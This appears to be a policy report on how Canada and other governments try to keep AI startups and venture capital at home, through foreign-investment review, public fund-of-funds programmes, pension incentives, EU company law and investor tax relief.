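The net benefit review, one of two ways the government can review a foreign purchase under the Investment Canada Act, applies when a foreign company takes direct control of a large Canadian business. The threshold for private buyers from the United States and other trade partners was about C$2.1 billion in 2025. The buyer has to satisfy the responsible minister that the purchase is likely to benefit Canada, and often promises to keep jobs or research in the country for several years. Most AI companies sell for far less than the threshold. For example, Element AI's price was about C$300 million.

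The federal government can review a full purchase or minority investment of any size on national security grounds. Its guidelines list AI among the sensitive technologies that may lead to a review. The federal cabinet can block a purchase, attach conditions or order the buyer to sell the business after the deal has closed.

Canada rarely blocks foreign purchases of its companies. In 2008 it stopped an American company from buying the space business of MacDonald, Dettwiler and Associates, and in 2018 it stopped a Chinese state-owned company from buying the construction company Aecon. It did not block any of the sales in the table, and there is no well-known case of it blocking a foreign purchase of an AI developer. Blocked purchases are hard to count exactly because the government does not name every company it reviews, and buyers can withdraw before a decision.

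AMD's purchase of Taalas may have been large enough for a net benefit review. Scott reported in August 2026 that the deal still needed regulatory approval, and AMD completed it about three months later. China was much stricter with Meta's purchase of Manus, forcing Meta to give up the company after the deal had closed.

A flip can take a company outside the net benefit review. If Harbord has a Delaware parent, an American company that buys the parent gains control of the Toronto business only indirectly. Canada then generally requires notice of the purchase but not approval, though it can still review the purchase on national security grounds. If an American company only hires the engineers and licenses the software, the deal may avoid both reviews because the company does not buy a Canadian business.

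## What governments do to keep companies and capital at home

Governments try to keep startups at home mainly by adding public money to private venture funds, pressing pension managers to invest in young companies, simplifying company law and cutting investors' taxes. The evidence is most favourable for public money invested alongside a larger amount of private money. Tax breaks for investors tend to increase investment but don't clearly produce more successful companies.

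### Canada's C$1.75 billion plan

In October 2026 the Canadian government announced how it would divide C$1.75 billion of new venture capital. The largest part is for funds of funds, which invest in venture funds instead of directly in companies.

| Programme | Purpose | Public money (C$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Venture and Growth Capital Catalyst Initiative (Growth VCCI) | Funds of funds | 700 |
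| | Life sciences funds | 200 |
| | New fund managers | 100 |
| Early and Growth Stage Investment Strategy | Companies at Series B and later | 675 |
| | Pre-seed and seed companies | 75 |

The total is close to the C$1.8 billion that Canadian venture funds raised in 2025, although the government will spend it over several years. Scott (2026) reports in *Feds to reveal breakdown of $750-million VC funding envelope* that the government also hopes to attract at least C$3.8 billion of private money.

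Managers chosen for Growth VCCI must raise C$3 from private investors for every C$1 of public money (McIntyre, *Ottawa opens bids for its new $1.75B venture funding program*, 2026). To attract those investors, the government offers them better terms than it takes itself. The *Discussion guide* (2026), a consultation paper from the federal industry department (ISED), proposed two versions of these terms. In one, private investors first get their capital back plus 7% a year. The government then gets its capital back plus 3% a year, and the two share the rest in proportion to what they put in.

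Suppose a fund of funds has C$300 million from private investors and C$100 million from the government, invests it all at once, and pays everything out after ten years. The table leaves out the managers' fees and share of profits.

| Value after ten years (C$ million) | Private investors, equal terms | Government, equal terms | Private investors, proposed terms | Government, proposed terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
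| 300 | 225 | 75 | 300 | 0 |
| 600 | 450 | 150 | 590 | 10 |
| 913 | 685 | 228 | 731 | 182 |
| 1,200 | 900 | 300 | 947 | 253 |

If the fund loses a quarter of its value, the government loses its whole investment and the private investors lose nothing. In the third row, the fund grows by 8.6% a year, the latest ten-year return for Canadian venture funds, and the private investors earn about 9.3%. The terms therefore help private investors a lot when a fund does badly but add little when it does about as well as usual. An extra 0.7 percentage points a year may not persuade a pension fund that expects better returns abroad. Protection against losses also gives private investors less reason to choose managers carefully.

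Israel instead rewarded investors for success through its Yozma programme, which began in 1993 with US$100 million. Most of the money went into ten new venture funds. Each fund needed an Israeli financial institution and an experienced foreign investor as partners, and the private partners could later buy out the government's share at cost plus interest. This let them keep nearly all of the gain if the fund did well, but they had no protection if it failed. Most of the funds used the buyout option. Israel's venture industry grew quickly afterwards, though the arrival of many engineers from the former Soviet Union and the technology boom of the late 1990s also helped.

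Canada's three earlier programmes put C$1.2 billion of federal money into venture funds. The one that began in 2017 raised more than C$1.8 billion, including C$1.4 billion from private investors, according to BDC's *Venture Capital Catalyst Initiative (VCCI)*. These figures show that managers can meet a matching requirement, but not how much of the private money would have gone into Canadian venture funds anyway.

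The new money will also arrive late. The government first announced Growth VCCI in 2024 and is accepting applications for the funds of funds until 21 January 2027. Soltys estimates from past programmes that fund managers might wait another 12 to 18 months for the money, and startups longer, so a company that needs a Series A in 2027 will probably get no help from the programme. Soltys suspects that BDC, which manages the whole plan and also runs a C$6 billion defence programme, has become a bottleneck.

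### Early or late stages?

Investor groups spent months arguing over the C$750 million for the Early and Growth Stage Investment Strategy. CVCA, the venture capital trade body, wanted all of it to go to funds that could lead Series B and later rounds. Its *Recommendations on the Proposed $750M Early Growth-Stage Funding Envelope* (2026) responded to a request from officials for advice on the design. The National Angel Capital Organization (NACO) wanted C$500 million to match private investment in pre-seed and seed rounds, and C$250 million for the running costs of angel networks, early-stage funds and similar organisations. Each group asked for money that its own members would probably manage or receive.

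The Canadian Startup Capital Association, a newer group, proposed 10% to 20% for the youngest companies. The government chose 10% (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canadian VC industry hails federal funding boost*). NACO's chief executive, Claudio Rojas, still called this a "positive development" because earlier programmes had not reached companies at that stage. John Ruffolo of Maverix said an emphasis on growth had been missing.

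The market data support CVCA's position, since Canadian money is scarcest in later rounds. But in large rounds with plenty of foreign interest, public money is also most likely to replace an investor who would have paid anyway. Public seed funding is more likely to determine whether a company exists.

Which stage to fund therefore depends on the government's aim. Displacing a San Francisco fund from a Series B serves that aim if the government wants Canadians to own more of the companies that succeed, but not if it wants more Canadian companies.

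For that second aim, C$675 million is a small sum. Over five years, it comes to C$135 million a year, about 3% of what foreign investors put into Canadian rounds of C$50 million or more in 2025. An equal amount of private money would raise that share to 6%. The C$75 million in seed money would pay for 150 investments of C$500,000 each.

### Public stakes in AI companies

Canada has also begun to buy shares in AI companies directly. Its June 2026 AI strategy created a C$500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund, which can take equity stakes in promising AI companies (Scott, 2026, *Canada’s AI strategy looks to shift government from startup supporter to stakeholder*). The government said the Canada Strong Fund, its C$25 billion sovereign wealth fund, might make similar investments. Previously, the government had mostly given companies grants and loans and left equity investment to venture funds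 and BDC.

Lucy Hargreaves, who runs the think tank Build Canada, objected that the strategy made the government the venture capitalist "instead of unleashing private capital". Laurent Carbonneau of the Council of Canadian Innovators worried about officials choosing companies case by case and doubted that having the government as a shareholder would give a company a reason to grow in Canada.

Direct stakes give the government more control over where a company is based than investing through two layers of private funds. The government invested up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere on the condition that the company stay in Canada, and few fund managers would insist on that if they expected a move to bring higher returns. But this investment is more than three times the size of the Tech Growth Fund, so if Cohere fails, taxpayers will lose far more than they would on a varied group of smaller companies.

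### Does public money add to private money?

Canada is the best-known example of public support that backfired. From the 1980s, governments gave tax credits to people who bought shares in labour-sponsored funds, which are venture funds sponsored by trade unions. A saver who invested C$5,000 typically got back C$750 from the federal government and C$750 from the province, and had to hold the shares for eight years. Even if the fund returned only the C$5,000, the saver made C$1,500 on a net outlay of C$3,500, or about 4.6% a year.

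These funds could therefore raise money without investing it well, and could pay more for startups than funds whose investors received no credit. In *Crowding Out Private Equity* (2006), Cumming and MacIntosh argued that this competition lowered the returns other funds could expect, so those funds' limited partners put in less. Using Canadian data up to 2001, they estimated that the labour-sponsored funds displaced so much other investment that the total supply of venture capital fell.

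Such a strong result is hard to establish, because nobody can observe how much private money would have come in without the credits. Governments may also have expanded the programmes where private investors were already scarce. But the mechanism is plausible, and the funds' poor returns are consistent with it. Ontario ended its credit after the 2011 tax year. The federal government began to phase out its credit, then restored it in 2016 for funds registered with a province.

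International evidence on government-backed venture capital is more encouraging. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) compared companies in 25 countries that raised venture capital between 2000 and 2008. Companies with both government-backed and private investors raised more than those with only private investors, and much more than those with only government-backed investors. Markets with more government-backed venture capital also had more venture-funded companies and more money per company, which suggests that public money did not simply replace private money.

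Companies with both kinds of investor were also more likely to have a successful exit, mainly because they had raised more money. Some of this could be a selection effect, since companies that attract both kinds may be better to begin with.

Companies' results seem to depend on how much of their money comes from government-backed funds. In a 2010 working version of the same paper, companies that got a moderate part of their money from these funds did better than those with only private funding, while companies that got a large part did worse. The weak results came mostly from periods when private venture capital was plentiful.

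Growth VCCI looks much more like the arrangements this research found to work than like the labour-sponsored funds. Private managers choose the investments, and the government supplies at most a quarter of each fund of funds. The program will also arrive while private fundraising is weak, if the slump lasts until the money is available. Its main resemblance to the labour-sponsored funds is the payout order, which lets investors earn an acceptable return even if the fund performs poorly.

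### Pension savings

The eight largest Canadian public pension managers, often called the Maple 8, invest more than C$2 trillion between them. An extra 0.1% of that would be C$2 billion, twice the size of Growth VCCI. In *Investors look to the Maple 8 for help* (McIntyre, 2026), investors argue that Growth VCCI will reach its full value only if these managers take part.

Canada has so far relied on incentives. Benefits Canada lists Growth VCCI among several 2025 budget measures to encourage pension funds and other institutions to invest at home. In an earlier draft obtained by The Logic, the government acknowledged that pension funds "often face challenges in terms of scale and transaction sizes" when they invest in venture capital. A fund of funds partly solves this by accepting larger investments. A pension manager that wants to own no more than a fifth of any fund could put C$80 million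 into the C$400 million fund in the example above, compared with C$33 million into an average-sized Canadian venture fund. ISED also proposed fee discounts for large private investors, but a fund of funds charges its own fees on top of those of the venture funds it backs.

Pension managers object that the money belongs to their members. CPP Investments, which manages the reserves of the national pension plan, must by law seek the best return it can without undue risk of loss. Quebec's CDPQ must also contribute to the province's economic development. This duty can conflict with seeking returns, as it did with CDPQ's investment in the Montreal company Element AI, which sold for less than it had raised.

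In the Mansion House Accord of May 2025, 17 large British workplace pension providers pledged to put at least 10% of their default funds into private markets by 2030, with at least half of that in the UK. Default funds hold the savings of people who do not choose their own investments. The British government expected the pledge to release about £50 billion, including £25 billion for the UK.

Little of that may reach AI startups. Private markets include infrastructure, property and loans, so a provider could meet the pledge without investing in any venture funds. The pledge is also voluntary and subject to each provider's duty to its members. An earlier pledge, the Mansion House Compact of 2023, set a more specific goal of 5% in unlisted company shares by 2030. The Association of British Insurers put the signatories' share at 0.36% in early 2024. In June 2025 the government introduced a pensions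 bill with a reserve power to make schemes invest set proportions in private assets.

The cost to a saver could be modest. Suppose £100,000 stays in a pension for 30 years and would otherwise earn 5% a year. If 5% of the pension is held in British private assets that earn one percentage point less, the final pot is about £426,000 instead of £432,000. Savers would have a stronger complaint if the shortfall were larger or if governments kept adding causes for pensions to support. If the assets earn as much as the alternatives, a manager who cares only about returns should need no pressure to buy them, except perhaps to overcome the trouble of entering an unfamiliar market.

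France has few large pension funds because workers' contributions mostly pay the pensions of current retirees, so it turned mainly to insurers. Under the Tibi initiative, named after the economist Philippe Tibi, institutions promised €6 billion for technology funds by the end of 2022 and another €7 billion by the end of 2026. A committee accredits the funds, but each institution decides which to back. The first phase concentrated on late-stage funds and funds that buy listed technology shares, and the second added funds that invest in younger companies.

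Tibi leaves the institutions responsible for choosing funds, which partly answers the objection about returns. Its effect is hard to measure because startups almost everywhere, not just in France, raised much more money in 2021 than in 2019, and some insurers may have counted investments they already planned to make.

### A common company form for Europe

Founders in the European Union choose between 27 national systems of company law. An investor from Munich who backs companies in Tallinn, Lisbon and Milan may need lawyers in each country, which is one reason some founders find a Delaware parent simpler. The EU has had a European company form, the *Societas Europaea*, since 2004, but it requires €120,000 of capital and suits large groups better than startups.

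In March 2026 the European Commission proposed a new company form called EU Inc. Founders could register an EU Inc. online within 48 hours for less than €100, with no minimum capital, and could use the same form in every member country. Employees with stock options would pay tax on them only when they sell the shares. The European Parliament and the member governments must approve the proposal before it can take effect. The Commission asked them to agree by the end of 2026, but founders would still have to wait after that for the rules to begin to apply.

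There is good evidence that founders respond to cheaper incorporation. Around 2000, the EU's highest court ruled that a member state had to recognise companies registered elsewhere in the EU, even if they did all their business in that member state. Becht, Mayer and Wagner (2008), in *Where Do Firms Incorporate?*, found that the number of British companies set up from other EU countries then rose sharply. Most of the increase came from countries with high minimum capital requirements and registration costs.

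EU Inc. may still not keep venture-backed companies in Europe. The founders in that study mostly wanted to avoid paperwork and costs at home, and their businesses stayed where they were. The European companies that moved to the United States seem to have done so mainly to be near investors, and a new legal form would not bring investors closer. American angel investors also could not claim the QSBS tax exemption on shares in an EU Inc.

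The proposal could help more with investment inside Europe. If a Paris fund can use the same documents in Warsaw as at home, it may back more companies there and give founders an alternative to American money. Founders would still face different income taxes, employment laws and insolvency rules in each country.

### Tax relief for investors

Britain's Enterprise Investment Scheme (EIS), which began in 1994, lets people reduce their income tax by 30% of what they invest in eligible young companies, on up to £1 million a year. If they hold the shares for at least three years, they pay no tax on the gain. If the company fails, they can deduct their net loss from their income. For the youngest companies, a related scheme allows a tax reduction of 50% of the investment. Companies need a permanent place of business in the UK but do not have to be incorporated there.

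In April 2026 Britain doubled the amount that most companies can raise under the scheme to £10 million a year and £24 million in total. Companies that do a lot of research can raise £20 million a year and £40 million in total, so an AI developer could now use the scheme well past its seed round.

John Manley, a former Canadian industry minister, wants Canada to let technology companies issue flow-through shares, as its mining companies already do. In mining, these shares pass the company's tax deduction for exploration costs to its investors. A young company with no profits can't use the deduction itself, but an investor with taxable income can. Manley, who volunteers for the campaign promoting the idea, estimates in *Flow-Through Shares Could Ignite Tech Innovation* (2025) that a version for technology would bring in C$500 million a year, about 6% of all Canadian venture investment in 2025.

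The basic relief is a deduction, though Manley describes it as a tax credit of up to 100%, so an investor with a 53.5% tax rate saves C$53,500 on a C$100,000 investment. In return, the tax system treats the shares as having cost nothing, which makes the whole sale price a capital gain. The table compares investors who pay the top rate of income tax in Ontario or Britain and put C$100,000 or £100,000 into a startup.

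| Profit or loss after tax | Ordinary Canadian shares | Flow-through shares | British EIS shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company fails | –C$73,250 | –C$46,500 | –£38,500 |
| Investor sells at the original price | None | C$26,750 | £30,000 |
| Investor sells at ten times the price | C$659,250 | C$686,000 | £930,000 |

Flow-through shares mostly reduce an investor's loss when a company fails and add little to the gain from a big success. The Canada Growth Incentive in the November 2026 budget rewards success but does nothing for an investor whose company fails. McLauchlan reports that the government expects the incentive to attract investors and to encourage founders to build companies and early employees to accept shares. Flow-through shares would do little for founders, who rarely pay much for their shares, or for employees, who mostly receive options.

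Manley says Britain's schemes have raised £30 billion, supported more than 50,000 companies and created 400,000 jobs. Those totals include investments that people would have made without tax relief, which raise the government's cost for each new dollar invested. If investors bought C$500 million of flow-through shares in a year, they would save about C$268 million in tax at the start. If they would have invested half of the C$500 million anyway, the government would give up C$1.07 for every new dollar, before it collected any tax on later sales.

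*Investor Tax Credits and Entrepreneurship* (Denes, Howell and colleagues, 2023) examined tax credits for angel investors that 31 US states introduced at different times. Angel investment rose after a state introduced a credit, but the study found no significant effect on the creation or growth of young companies. Some of the new money replaced other financing. Professional angels also paid little attention to the credits, perhaps because recovering a third of an investment matters little to someone hoping to make 50 times the amount invested.

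That argument applies less to relief on large gains. *Capital Gains Taxation and Funding for Start-Ups* (Edwards and Todtenhaupt, 2020) found that the 2010 change making QSBS gains fully exempt from US federal tax raised the amount invested in a typical funding round of eligible companies by about 12%. This does not show that the change led to more or better companies, but it suggests that Canada's new exemption is more likely than flow-through shares to influence experienced investors. Neither measure would help much with the largest rounds, where most of the money comes from institutions and corporations.

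### The case for letting some companies go

Some researchers doubt that governments should try so hard to keep companies and investors domestic. *Cross-Border Venture Capital Investments* (Bradley, Duruflé and colleagues, 2019) reviews research on the benefits and possible losses from foreign investment. Foreign investors can finance rounds that local funds cannot, and they know customers and potential acquirers in larger markets. Yozma's designers valued these benefits so highly that they required each fund to have a foreign partner.

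Americans who own part of Canada's successful startups also own part of the ones that fail, so they share the losses. If Canadian pension money earns as much in other investments as it would in Canadian startups, the country's savers lose nothing on average when Americans fund those startups instead. Any loss to Canada comes from what happens to the companies' managers, research and later taxes.

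Domnick and colleagues conclude that relocation can help or harm the home country, depending on the company. A "virtual" move that gives a company access to foreign investors may help it grow, but the home country would be harmed if it lost all of the company's activities. They recommend that governments support startups as they expand abroad and try to keep valuable work such as research at home, by improving access to finance and skilled staff and by simplifying regulation.

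Geneviève Bouthillier, who runs BDC's investment arm, calls Canada's dependence on foreign capital an "economic sovereignty issue" in BetaKit's *Canada’s early-stage investment gap “now a sovereignty issue,” BDC says*. She argues that when growing companies leave, Canada loses both their future contribution to the economy and the returns on early investments in them. The claim about lost returns is only partly right, because Canadian seed investors keep their shares when a company moves and may sell them for more. Loss of control is a more serious concern when the government relies on a company's AI models, because a foreign parent has to obey another country's laws.

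The Canadian government has followed both views. For Growth VCCI, ISED proposed to count a company as Canadian, wherever it is incorporated, if its headquarters or most of its senior executives are in Canada and most of its operations or full-time staff are also there. Harbord would still qualify after a flip, as long as it kept its executives and engineers in Toronto. The test applies only when a fund first invests, so Harbord could move to San Francisco the following year without putting the fund in breach. By contrast, the conditions on the government's investment in Cohere also cover incorporation.
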